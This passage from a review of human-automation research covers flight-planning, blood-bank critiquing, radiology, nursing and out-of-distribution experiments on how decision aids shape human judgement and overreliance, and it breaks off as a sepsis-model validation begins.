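*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Flight planning is a large part of a dispatcher's job, so they might have been better prepared than the pilots to recognise a bad route. The researchers asked when the program's suggestions improved or worsened the dispatchers' planning, and how the suggestions changed their thinking. They also asked how well dispatchers could judge a situation that called for a new route and find a suitable one.

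In their 1997 paper, Smith and colleagues brought together the results for the 27 dispatchers and the 30 pilots. They found that an early suggestion influenced how participants evaluated alternative routes. It also influenced their situation assessment, which is their judgement of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

In Case 3, situation assessment meant judging whether the gap between the storms would stay open. A pilot who took the forecast as certain could compare the two routes carefully and still prefer the eastern one, since it avoided the bad weather on the forecast map. Telling him to compare them more carefully would not help much, because his mistake was treating the forecast as certain. He would also be a poor check on the program, because he relied on the same assumption that made its suggestion unsafe.

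A larger sample helps with the statistical problem, though perhaps less than expected. If the dispatchers had divided evenly among the three versions and chosen routes in about the same proportions as the pilots, eight of 19 people in the automatic group would have taken the eastern route, compared with two of 19 sketchers. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that difference. The dispatchers would therefore have to show a somewhat stronger effect than the pilots did for the difference in final choices to be convincing.

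Repeating the experiment with dispatchers extended the findings to another profession, but the evidence of harm still comes from one set of storms and one fault in the program. The dispatchers used the same program as the pilots, and the poor suggestion again came in Case 3. A different fault, such as misjudging fuel use or the aircraft's maximum altitude, might produce errors that pilots would notice immediately.

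### What carries over to learned systems

The flight planner searched for routes using rules that programmers had written, rather than learning from data. It treated forecasts in a simplified way that the researchers could describe in one sentence, so they could predict that it would fail in Case 3 and prepare the case in advance. With a learned system, researchers usually have to find such cases by testing or create them artificially.

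The pilots saw a complete and plausible route before they had assessed the weather themselves, and this affected what they examined afterwards. The effect did not depend on how the program found the route. A learned model can present a route, a diagnosis or a ranking of job applicants in the same way, so it is reasonable to expect a similar effect on situation assessment, although the flight-planning experiments do not show how large it would be.

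Case 3 was in one respect an easy test of human oversight, because the pilots knew what the program left out. They all understood that forecasts can be wrong, and they could see the storms on the map. When a learned model relies on a shortcut, its user may not know about it. For instance, a dermatologist using a model that responds to surgical ink can see the ink in the photograph but may not suspect that it affects the result.

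Flight planning may make people unusually dependent on the computer because there are so many possible routes that finding an efficient one by hand takes considerable work. With a yes-or-no question, people can more easily form an opinion before seeing the machine's answer. The weak effect in Case 4, where the pilots had few plausible routes to consider, fits this idea, but one case is not enough to confirm it.

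*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) returns to the question with newer forms of AI support. It compares recommendations, which encourage pilots to reason backwards from a proposed decision, with continuous support, which helps them evaluate their surroundings even during normal flight. The continuous version makes no recommendation, to avoid biasing the pilots.

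## Experiments on whether the machine should propose first or check afterwards

Another way to keep a recommendation from shaping a person's first view is to let the person work first and have the program check the result, which designers call critiquing. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, defines a critiquing system, or critic, as one that takes a description of the problem and the user's own solution, finished or not, and returns comments on that solution. An ordinary expert system takes only the description and returns a solution.

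Suppose the user crosses out one possible diagnosis. The program compares this step with its stored knowledge and displays a message only if it finds a conflict. The message explains the problem, and the user decides whether to change the step or leave it.

A program can make this comparison by working out its own full solution and looking for differences. It can also test the user's solution against particular rules without solving the problem, much as a spell-checker can flag "recieve" without being able to write the text. A program of the second kind can be useful even with very incomplete knowledge, so Irandoust considers critics well suited to open-ended fields, where nobody can write down everything relevant.

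### Finding antibodies in a patient's blood

The Ohio State group behind the flight-planning experiments also studied critiquing in blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells, and a mistake can cause prolonged illness or death. According to *Computers to aid blood typing*, a news article that cites Philip Smith of that group, there are more than 400 possible antibodies beyond the familiar blood groups, though fewer than one person in ten has an unusual one.

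The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of test cells whose antigens, or surface markers, are known. An antibody normally reacts with cells that carry its antigen. The basic rule, according to lecture slides from ARUP, a laboratory organisation at the University of Utah, is that if the serum does not react with a cell that carries an antigen, the patient probably lacks the matching antibody and the technologist can rule it out. The technologist then looks for an antibody, or a combination of antibodies, that explains the reactions that did occur.

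The rule has exceptions that even trained people overlook. *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993) describes a program that teaches students to handle them. Some cells carry both an antigen called s and its alternative, S. These cells may react only weakly with the antibody to s, or not at all, so a missing reaction is weak evidence that the antibody is absent. If a student uses such a cell to rule out the antibody, the program immediately displays a message explaining the risk. It also responds when a student uses enzyme-treated cells to rule out an antibody called anti-Fya, because the enzymes destroy the reaction.

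The program can catch these slips because students record their reasoning as they go. They mark each antibody as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed, and the program compares the marks with a model of expert practice. Students can also ask how the program would interpret a set of results, but they are instructed to try it themselves first. Arrows then appear only beside the antibodies for which the student failed to draw the right conclusion.

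The program also checks the final answer, based on how common that answer is in the population and how likely the test results would be if it were correct. One expert calls implausible answers "unicorns" and advises students who reach one to go back over their work. The check can expose an error even when each of the student's steps looked reasonable. But rare combinations do occur, and a technologist who correctly finds one would get a warning she doesn't need.

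### How a gap in the program's knowledge matters less

Suppose a program's designers left out a particular antibody. If the program proposes a diagnosis, it will name something else, and the technologist will start with a wrong answer on the screen. If it only checks her work, it may have no rule that conflicts with her correct answer, in which case the gap does no harm. It may also object wrongly, but she has just done the step and remembers her reasons for it. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, argue that having done the work herself gives the user a basis for judging the computer's reasoning.

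Let e be the person's error rate when working alone. Let c be the share of those errors that the critic's comments lead the person to correct, and h the share of correct answers that the person abandons because of a mistaken comment. Then

joint error rate = e · (1 − c) + (1 − e) · h

Suppose people working alone get 20% of cases wrong, and a program checks their answers afterwards. On familiar cases, if the check leads them to correct 80% of their errors and to change 1% of their correct answers to wrong ones, the final error rate is about 5%. On cases that fall into a gap in the program's knowledge, they might correct none of their errors and change 5% of their correct answers to wrong ones. The error rate would then be 24%, slightly worse than working alone. If a program instead proposed a wrong answer first in these cases and 60% of its users accepted it, at least 60% of the decisions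 would be wrong.

The advantage depends on h staying small. A critic that works out its own solution would get these cases wrong and then display an objection to every correct answer, which makes h harder to keep small. Experiments are needed to test whether people reject mistaken objections.

### The blood-bank experiments

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020, an online reissue of work from the 1990s) reports a pilot study of 32 certified technologists that compared two versions of a computer program. The first completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. With the second, the technologist did the whole analysis and the program commented on mistakes. The technologists made 29% more errors with the first version.

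This is a relative figure, equivalent to 18 errors where the critic's users made 14. It also compares two aids with each other rather than an aid with no aid. The automatic version may have introduced errors, the critic may have prevented some that technologists would have made without help, or both. Still, the automatic version acted only when the technologist asked, so even help on request seems to have left people less able to apply their own expertise than doing the steps themselves.

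In the AIDA study, one group of technologists solved four cases with the critic and another solved them without any decision support. The group with the critic had a significantly lower rate of misdiagnosis across the four cases (p < 0.000005). The task was one the technologists did in their own jobs.

The program's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of the four cases. On that case, Guerlain and colleagues report only "a trend for improved performance" among technologists who used the critic, compared with those who worked unaided. They contrast this with the difficulty people usually have in recovering from the faulty reasoning of a brittle, partly automated aid. The pilots with automatic suggestions had, if anything, done worse than unaided pilots on the case their program handled poorly.

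However, a trend in one case is weak evidence. The strong overall result does not settle the question either, because the program's knowledge was adequate for the other three cases. A program with partial knowledge of a case can also still catch ordinary slips, so a benefit in that case does not necessarily mean that users recognized that a comment was mistaken.

The study also had no group that received a proposed diagnosis for the weak case. The argument that critiquing does less harm than proposing therefore combines separate comparisons from the pilot study and this one with a reasonable explanation of their results. This is decent evidence for the design, but it does not directly test the claim about brittleness.

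A critic has fewer errors to catch in routine laboratory work than in the experiments, probably because researchers need hard cases to see any difference between groups. *Procedural errors in antibody identification* (2020) reviewed 1,057 analyses done over one year in a working laboratory and found 41 procedural errors but no wrong identifications. In 25 of the 41, the technologist had chosen the wrong cells for ruling out antibodies, which is the sort of step a critic can check. With so few errors to catch, false alarms matter a great deal. If a critic wrongly objected in 5% of the 1,016 analyses without an error, it would display about 51 mistaken warnings, more than the 41 real errors.

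### Answering before seeing a learned model's advice

A critiquing system like AIDA needs intermediate steps to compare, but many learned models produce only an answer. With those models, designers can still ask the person for a provisional answer before showing the model's.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to read X-rays. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right, and were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

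Reducing the model's influence on a person's decisions helps only if the person is right more often than the model when the two disagree. A hospital that required clinicians to answer before seeing the model's output might therefore get slightly worse results for years, then benefit from the rule when a new scanner made the model less accurate.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) examined how often people accept wrong advice from an AI. Its 199 participants chose healthier replacements for ingredients in meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others used designs intended to make them think first, including one that required an initial decision. People who used these designs accepted wrong suggestions less often, but they gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced this most. A company that chose its interface by user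 satisfaction would therefore be inclined to remove the most effective designs.

People who answer before consulting an AI system can still rely on it too much. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports on a trial of Prof. Valmed, an AI system that helps doctors with diagnosis. Before consulting it, the doctors in the AI group were right in 22% of the rheumatology cases and rated their confidence at 39% on average. After consulting it, they were right in 33%, and their confidence rose to 57%. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 17 to 24 points, and the analysis suggested substantial overreliance.

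Doctors who worked in their usual way did just as well, with an accuracy of 35.0% against 33.3% for the AI group, according to the rheumatology news site RheumNow. It also reports that only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatology specialists. Many participants may therefore have half expected to be wrong and had little reason to defend their first diagnosis against a plausible alternative. The published comparison is between doctors with and without the AI, so it can't show whether overreliance would have been worse if the system's diagnosis had come first.

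In these experiments, the AI gave a complete answer even when it came second. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, 2025) tested something closer to critiquing. People making investment decisions used two AI systems. One recommended what to do, while the other, ExtendAI, built its comments on the user's own reasons. ExtendAI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. The small average gain is encouraging, but comments built on someone's own reasons may also be persuasive when they are wrong, and an average over all decisions cannot show whether that happened.

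### AI as a second reader of medical images

In medical imaging, people often call software a second reader if a doctor interprets the image alone before seeing the software's findings. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, simulated this arrangement with 231 doctors from Turkish emergency departments. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can kill, and a small one may show on an X-ray only as a faint line.

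Each doctor looked at 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. For each one, the doctor first said whether a pneumothorax was present, or asked for a CT scan if unsure. The doctor then saw the same X-ray with the software's output, which marked any pneumothorax with a coloured box and a score and left the other images unmarked, and said whether to order a scan.

Five of the X-rays showed subtle cases, the kind in which a second reader ought to help. In the simulation, doctors initially answered "no" to these 339 times, and after seeing the box they ordered a scan in 211 of those instances (62%). Doctors spotted 55% of the subtle cases at first, and the share they had either spotted or sent for a scan rose to 85% afterwards.

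But the software was right about all 20 X-rays, because the researchers included only images it had read correctly. The study therefore measured how doctors respond to correct marks, as Cırıl and colleagues state. If the software had missed a faint pneumothorax, the doctor would have seen an unmarked image, just as for a healthy lung. A doctor who had suspected something might then have decided against the scan.

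The headline result is less reliable than the figures for subtle cases. Doctors' stated intention to order a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7% across all the X-rays. However, the first question offered a scan only to doctors who were unsure, so the researchers counted those who answered "yes, there is a pneumothorax" as not ordering one. This difference between the questions may explain part of the rise. About 30% of the paired answers also contradicted each other. The first problem affects the 211 changes of mind less, because those doctors had started with a plain "no". Some might still have changed their minds on a second look without any software, and the study had no comparison group to test that.

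### The case against critiquing

Having the machine check afterwards could take longer, since the person has to do the whole job before the machine contributes anything. But Fogliato and colleagues found that requiring a provisional answer did not lengthen the radiologists' work. In the rheumatology trial, doctors with the AI took 94 seconds on average and those with their usual resources took 206, so advice that follows a first answer can still save time if it replaces a search for information. Neither result is much evidence about tasks like flight planning, where finding a good solution by hand is slow. A computer that only critiqued the person's plan would leave them to do that slow work, and avoiding it is much of the reason for having a computer.

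False alarms are a better-documented problem. Hospital software that warns doctors about a prescription they have just entered is in effect a critic. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, so a high rate does not prove that doctors had stopped reading the alerts. But a doctor who rightly dismisses nine warnings has some reason to expect that the tenth is useless too. The AIDA trial, with four cases, was too short to show whether technologists would have come to expect useless warnings after months of use.

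Users may also become attached to their first answer. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study were less willing to agree with correct advice once they had committed to an answer. In the pneumothorax simulation, doctors first said "no" to a subtle case in 339 instances. In 128 of these, they still did not order a scan despite a correct mark on the image. The simulation cannot show whether they were anchored to their first answer or judged that the patient didn't need a scan.

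The hardest objection to answer is that the person and the program may make the same mistakes. A critic that treated weather forecasts as certain would not have flagged the pilots' route between two storms, and might have flagged the safer western route for its turbulence. Learned systems can acquire such gaps from the people they are meant to check. If a model is trained on reports by radiologists who tended to miss faint lines near the top of the lung, it may miss them too.

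The size of this effect depends on how far the errors overlap. Suppose a doctor and a program each miss 10% of cases. If their misses are independent, only 1% of cases will get past both, but if they miss the same cases, 10% will, and the second reading adds nothing. Their individual error rates are the same either way, so researchers have to record which cases each gets wrong, and include some that the software misses. The pneumothorax simulation left out cases that the software misses. The weak case in the AIDA study comes closer, but a rate of overlap cannot be estimated from one case.

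A critic's silence may also change how carefully people work. After a year of using one, a technologist might take the absence of a message as approval and stop checking whether she chose the right cells. The formula for the joint error rate assumes that e, her own error rate, is fixed. If e rose from 20% to 30% because technologists relied on the critic, they would do worse than unaided technologists in the cases where it could not help.

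## Controlled experiments with people and learned aids

In the flight-planning and blood-bank experiments, the researchers knew their program's weakness beforehand and drew most of their evidence about it from a single case. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University later ran a much larger experiment in which the quality of an AI tool's predictions varied from patient to patient. Woods had argued in the 1980s that designers should evaluate person and machine as a single system.

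Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They acted as staff who monitor patients remotely and judge which ones will soon need urgent care. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases. A display showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the participant rated their concern about the patient from 0 to 10. The researchers counted high ratings for emergency patients and low ratings for the others as good performance.

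Participants worked under four conditions: with the display alone, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the tool than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the red bar "roundly overwhelmed" whatever effect the annotations had.

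The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants handled easily without it. When those cases came with misleading predictions, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. They therefore lost their advantage over the algorithm in the cases where a hospital would have needed nurses to correct it.

### How performance can fall by more than 100%

The 120% fall is the change in participants' concern, expressed as a percentage of how well they told emergency patients from the others without AI. It is not a fall in the share of correct answers, which could not exceed 100%.

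Suppose that without the tool, participants give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and non-emergency patients an average of 4, a difference of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers an emergency patient's rating from 7 to 3.7, the drop of 3.3 points is 110% of that difference, and participants are now less concerned about this patient than about a typical non-emergency patient. On the same scale, a correct prediction that raises the rating from 7 to 8.8 is a gain of 60%.

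These percentages do not show how many patients would have come to harm, because that depends partly on when a nurse would call a doctor. A nurse who calls at any rating above 3 would still call at 3.7, but one who waits for a 5 would not. The scale may also make losses look larger than gains. A rating of 7 can rise by only 3 points but can fall by 7, so judgments that were already good have more room to get worse than to improve.

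With 462 participants, the averages for these patients should be fairly precise. But each participant saw only ten cases, and few of those can have included a badly misleading prediction. A different set of patients might have produced a much smaller or larger loss.

### Cases unlike the training data

A case's similarity to the training data does not determine whether a model predicts it correctly. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, varied this similarity directly. They trained simple linear models for three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which of five professions a short online biography described.

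They left young defendants (under 25 in one task and under 26 in the other) and biographies shorter than 281 characters out of the training data. These became the out-of-distribution cases. For each task, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked each of them to judge ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group in six had no help at all. This table compares that group's accuracy with the model's:

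| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People's accuracy also fell on young defendants, to within 6 percentage points of the 50% that guessing would achieve. The model was hardly better than guessing, and people could do little to check it. This result goes against the usual reason for keeping a person in charge, which is that people cope better with the unexpected. With biographies, however, people were slightly more accurate on short ones than on long ones.

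On familiar cases, participants did worse than the model alone in all three tasks, with or without its help. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, but no version of the aid helped people do significantly better than the model. Liu and colleagues had expected people to recognise more of the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, and they point out that the gap could narrow merely because the model did worse on those cases.

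In the task about release terms, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. Answers from participants who never saw the predictions also matched them less often for young defendants. The difference may therefore arise because people and the model judge young defendants differently, rather than because people can tell when the model is wrong.

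On unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, participants were generally more likely to give the model's wrong answer when they saw it than when they worked without it. Liu and colleagues assigned people to the versions at random, so this is good evidence that seeing the predictions caused the difference.

In the profession task, however, people who saw the predictions were more accurate overall, and mostly on short biographies too. The model's accuracy was about 7 points lower on those, but it still did better than people alone, so following it helped. In the other two tasks, the display made no significant difference to accuracy. These averages combine right and wrong predictions, whereas the figure of 96% to 120% from the nursing experiment covers only the most misleading ones. Out-of-distribution cases are dangerous to a user mainly when the model gets many of them wrong and the user would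 have got them right alone.

### Whether explanations help

Showing users the reasons for a prediction might help them tell whether it is a good one. Liu and colleagues compared fixed explanations, which coloured the most important features, with interactive ones. The interactive ones let participants change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete a word from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

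The interactive version did not make people more accurate or less likely to accept wrong predictions. But in the two tasks about defendants, people who used it during the task were more likely to call the AI's help useful. They also took longer, spending 12 minutes compared with 7 in the versions without interaction.

Liu and colleagues then surveyed participants about which features had most influenced their decisions. In the reoffending task, those who had used interactive explanations named race and sex more often. Race did correlate with the outcome in that data, so participants had some basis for considering it, but Liu and colleagues warn that the explanations may have reinforced existing prejudices. They included the two features to see how people would use them, and advise against including them in a deployed system.

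A pilot study with 15 people suggests why explanations are hard to use. The model associated a violent charge with a lower chance of breaking release terms, but one participant thought it should be the opposite. Liu and colleagues propose that defendants may restrain themselves when the consequences are serious, in which case the pattern is real. Participants need knowledge of the subject to decide whether a surprising explanation reflects a real pattern or a mistake by the model. A dermatologist could much more easily reject an explanation that highlights surgical ink around a mole, because dermatologists know that ink does not cause cancer.

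Chen, Liao and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found no consistent evidence in earlier experiments that explanations improve decisions. Some of those experiments suggested that explanations increase overreliance when the AI is wrong. Results in medicine are also mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. They count 38 that reported better understanding or accuracy and 22 in which some styles of explanation added mental effort or encouraged overreliance. The two counts total 60, so at least seven studies must have found both.

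Few designers build explanations to help people detect unfamiliar cases, so the counts do not prove that explanations are useless for that purpose. A coloured feature shows what pushed the prediction up or down, but not whether the training data contained anyone like the person whose case is on the screen.

### Telling people which cases are unfamiliar

A more direct aid marks the unfamiliar cases. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an algorithm's numerical predictions, some of which were for outliers (out-of-distribution cases). Ideally they would have adjusted the predictions for outliers more than the others. For example, if a model's predictions are 2 units too low on familiar cases and 10 too low on outliers, someone who adds 6 every time ends up 4 too high on familiar cases and 4 too low on outliers.

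The experiment found this sort of compromise. Participants who faced a mixture of cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who faced only one kind. People could evidently learn roughly how far to correct the algorithm when all the cases were alike, but they did not separate the two kinds well enough when the cases were mixed.

A warning on outliers reduced the distance between participants' predictions and the best prediction by 35% on average. An endorsement, which told participants that a case resembled the training data, reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. The benefit also appeared in another experiment with cases only slightly outside the training range, where a warning might have been expected to matter less.

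This is the most encouraging result among these experiments, but it depends on whether a computer can identify the outliers from the recorded features. The computer could easily flag a 19-year-old for a model trained on defendants over 25. It could not flag ice for the braking model that records only speed, and endorsing that model's prediction on an icy road would do harm by assuring the driver that the case was familiar.

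A general warning about AI error does not need to identify particular cases, so it can cover failures nobody has anticipated. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in a medical setting to test whether warnings would stop people from adopting an AI system's bias. They conclude that warnings reduced this effect. But a general warning does not help users tell which predictions to trust, and they may respond by discounting all the advice, including the good advice.

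### Why most studies still favour people with AI

Strong and colleagues found that 76 of 87 medical studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive outcomes, which may seem to contradict the nursing experiment. They caution against treating their counts as a pooled estimate of the benefit, because the studies measured different things, including accuracy, time taken and whether users accepted the system. The counts also give a study with a tiny improvement the same weight as one with a large improvement.

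Even if all 76 had measured accuracy and found a sizeable gain, they could be right and the nursing experiment could be right too. Suppose doctors correctly interpret 80% of scans by themselves. With an AI tool they get 90% right when the tool is right, but only 30% when it is wrong. A study uses 200 scans, and the tool is wrong about ten of them. The doctors then get

190 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3 = 174

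scans right, or 87%. The study reports a gain of 7 points, although accuracy on the ten scans has fallen from 80% to 30%.

Suppose the hospital then changes its scanner and the tool becomes wrong on 30% of scans. If the doctors keep using it the same way, their accuracy falls to 72%, which is worse than having no tool. Their accuracy is the same with or without the tool when it is wrong on about one scan in six. The researchers could have foreseen this from the original study, but only if they recorded the doctors' accuracy separately for the scans the tool got wrong.

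Whether a result counts as positive also depends on the comparison. Most of these studies compare people using AI with people working alone. In the profession task, people who saw the model's predictions did better than people without them but worse than the model alone. This counts as a positive result when the comparison is with people working alone, even though involving a person made the results less accurate than the model's own. Strong and colleagues cite another analysis, of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two together seldom do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

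Because AI systems can be brittle, a hospital may keep a clinician in charge even if this slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary cases, expecting the clinician to prevent disasters on unusual ones. The nursing experiment suggests that the clinician may not prevent them. Even a large trial can't settle this question if it includes few unusual cases.

Averaging over people can obscure as much variation as averaging over cases. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts used an AI system to help score recordings for arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep. By the paper's measure, they adopted a median of about 46% of what the AI contributed, but individuals ranged from 10% to 78%. Some accepted false detections. Experts working with the AI typically did no better than the AI alone at finding individual events, but they often did better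 on the counts that matter clinically when they checked completed work with a system that showed its reasoning.

AI that performs well alone does not always improve the performance of people who use it. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (2025) describes experiments in which Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists, with disappointing results.

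### Language models as assistants

Most of the aids above produce a number or a category. A language model also gives a fluent argument and answers questions about it, so the user has more to check but may also be more easily persuaded. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer objective questions with the help of ChatGPT and studied which features of its replies they relied on. Participants took contradictions within an explanation as a sign that it was unreliable. They also looked for sources to verify details, and relied less often on wrong answers when those sources contained useful information.

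Both habits are sensible, but looking for contradictions works only if wrong answers tend to contain them. OpenAI's o1-mini got the kiwi problem wrong without contradicting itself, so a reader had to go back to the question to find the mistake. Sources are a better check because they provide evidence from outside the model, but only if the user opens them and they cover the new situation. A medical guideline published before a drug's side effect was discovered would support the model's outdated advice.

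People may also misjudge whether a language model has helped them. Morey, Rayo and Woods mention an experiment published in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Software developers with access to AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had finished 20% faster. The experiment concerned speed, and coding tools have changed a great deal since then, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to today's assistants. The developers' mistaken impression is more relevant here. If users can't tell whether a tool has sped up their own work over a whole task, their satisfaction is weak evidence that they would notice when its advice was worse than usual.

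### Automation bias and its rivals

Automation bias is a tendency to follow a machine's advice without questioning it. It can also lead someone to miss a problem because the machine has raised no alarm. Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* (2019) describes overworked or overly trusting people who start rubber-stamping the machine's advice, and notes that early studies of the bias dealt with aircraft autopilots. Like "overreliance" in the flight-planning experiments, the term often describes an outcome without explaining it. The usual explanation is that people check less carefully because they trust the machine.

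Morey, Rayo and Woods found that participants did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right. They conclude that the tool changed how participants thought about patients, and they deny that participants made too little effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI. This finding fits their explanation, but it doesn't by itself rule out low effort, because a nurse who barely glances at the chart won't recognise a wrong prediction either.

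In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Yet they gave its predictions too little weight overall, largely because they were too sure of their own information. A person can underweight a prediction and still follow it when it is wrong, even though underweighting seems to be the opposite of automation bias.

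Take a nurse who thinks, from the chart, that a patient has an 80% chance of an emergency, which is odds of 4 to 1. The tool wrongly puts the chance at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If emergencies are as common as non-emergencies, and the two judgements are independent and equally trustworthy, the correct way to combine them is to multiply the odds:

4 × 1/19 ≈ 0.21, a probability of about 17%

Suppose she gives the tool only half the weight it deserves, by taking the square root of its odds:

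4 × 1/√19 ≈ 0.92, a probability of about 48%

She has underused the tool by any ordinary standard, but her estimate has still fallen from 80% to 48%. She will therefore not call a doctor if she does so only when an emergency seems more likely than not.

In this example the nurse and the tool had separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* examines what happens when they share some evidence and the person counts it twice, which the paper calls correlation neglect. Suppose a normal oxygen reading puts the odds of an emergency at 1 to 4, while something else the nurse has noticed puts them at 3 to 1. Together they imply a 43% probability of an emergency. The tool uses only the oxygen reading and displays 20%. If the nurse treats this as new evidence, her estimate drops to 16%, even though she had already taken the oxygen reading into account.

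In the paper's mathematical model, an AI whose information is mostly separate from people's own always helps, even if people double-count the information they share with it. When the overlap is moderate, people would do better without a weak AI, but a more capable one can make up for the double counting. The nursing students could see the vital signs and laboratory results on the display, and the algorithm probably used many of the same figures, so double counting may have contributed to the loss. The paper's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how much people double-count in practice.

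A simpler explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have seen. The nursing experiment was well suited to producing this effect because participants saw a percentage and then gave a rating from 0 to 10, so they could easily turn a prediction of 20% into a 2. If anchoring was the main cause, the prediction should influence participants less when they choose an action, such as whether to visit the patient, and should still influence them when they know the number is arbitrary.

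If the influence comes from trust in the machine instead, an arbitrary number should have little effect, and the same prediction should have more effect when participants believe it comes from a successful AI than from a fellow student. To test for double counting, researchers could compare a tool that uses the displayed data with an equally accurate tool that uses data the nurse can't see, and tell participants which one they have. If participants double count, the tool that uses the displayed data should do more harm.

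The annotations provide some evidence that participants' attention changed. Participants who had annotations but no prediction showed a similar but weaker effect. The annotations contained no percentage or overall verdict, so they presumably worked by directing participants to some of the data and away from the rest. Eye tracking could test this by recording whether participants with a misleading prediction spent less time looking at the measurements that contradicted it. If they looked just as long but still ignored those measurements, the prediction more likely changed how they interpreted the data than what they noticed.

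These causes can act together, and they need different remedies. Hiding the percentage might reduce anchoring, but it might not affect attention if the annotations stay. Asking nurses to work harder would not stop them from counting the oxygen reading twice.

### From a course exercise to a hospital ward

Most participants in the nursing experiment were still learning to interpret the data on the display. They took part through a course-related activity, and no real patient depended on their answers. Rayo regards students as a relevant group because they will later use such tools, and most of the laboratory's earlier experiments had only 20 to 30 participants. The analysis also accounted for differences in clinical experience. But the experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to estimate precisely how well experienced staff resist a misleading prediction.

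Morey, Rayo and Woods say studies have not found that years of experience or familiarity with AI tools reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes. But a nurse on a ward has ways to recover that the participants lacked. She can look at the patient, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague, though she may also be looking after several other patients when the alarm sounds, which would give her less time to do so.

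Researchers have to include more wrong advice than a good tool would give, because otherwise most participants would never see any. If a tool seriously misleads its users once in 200 cases, only about one participant in 20 would meet such a case in a session of ten cases. Raising the rate exaggerates the average harm over the session. It does not necessarily exaggerate the harm done by each wrong prediction, and could reduce that harm by making participants suspicious. People who have seen months of correct predictions might be easier to mislead.

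Long use could also teach nurses where the tool is weak. A nurse who reviews 20 patients a shift would see a seriously misleading prediction about once every ten shifts. She could learn from it only if she found out what happened to the patient. What she learned would help her until the tool, the patients or the equipment changed.

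## Records of deployed systems: hospital validations and road investigations

A hospital that runs a model can compare the model's scores with what later happened to the patients. It knows how many patients the model scored, so it can calculate how often the model missed a case or raised a false alarm. Accident investigators start from a single event, which they can reconstruct second by second to work out why it happened. They can't say how often such events happen, because they don't study trips on which nothing went wrong.

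### A sepsis alert at a new hospital

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

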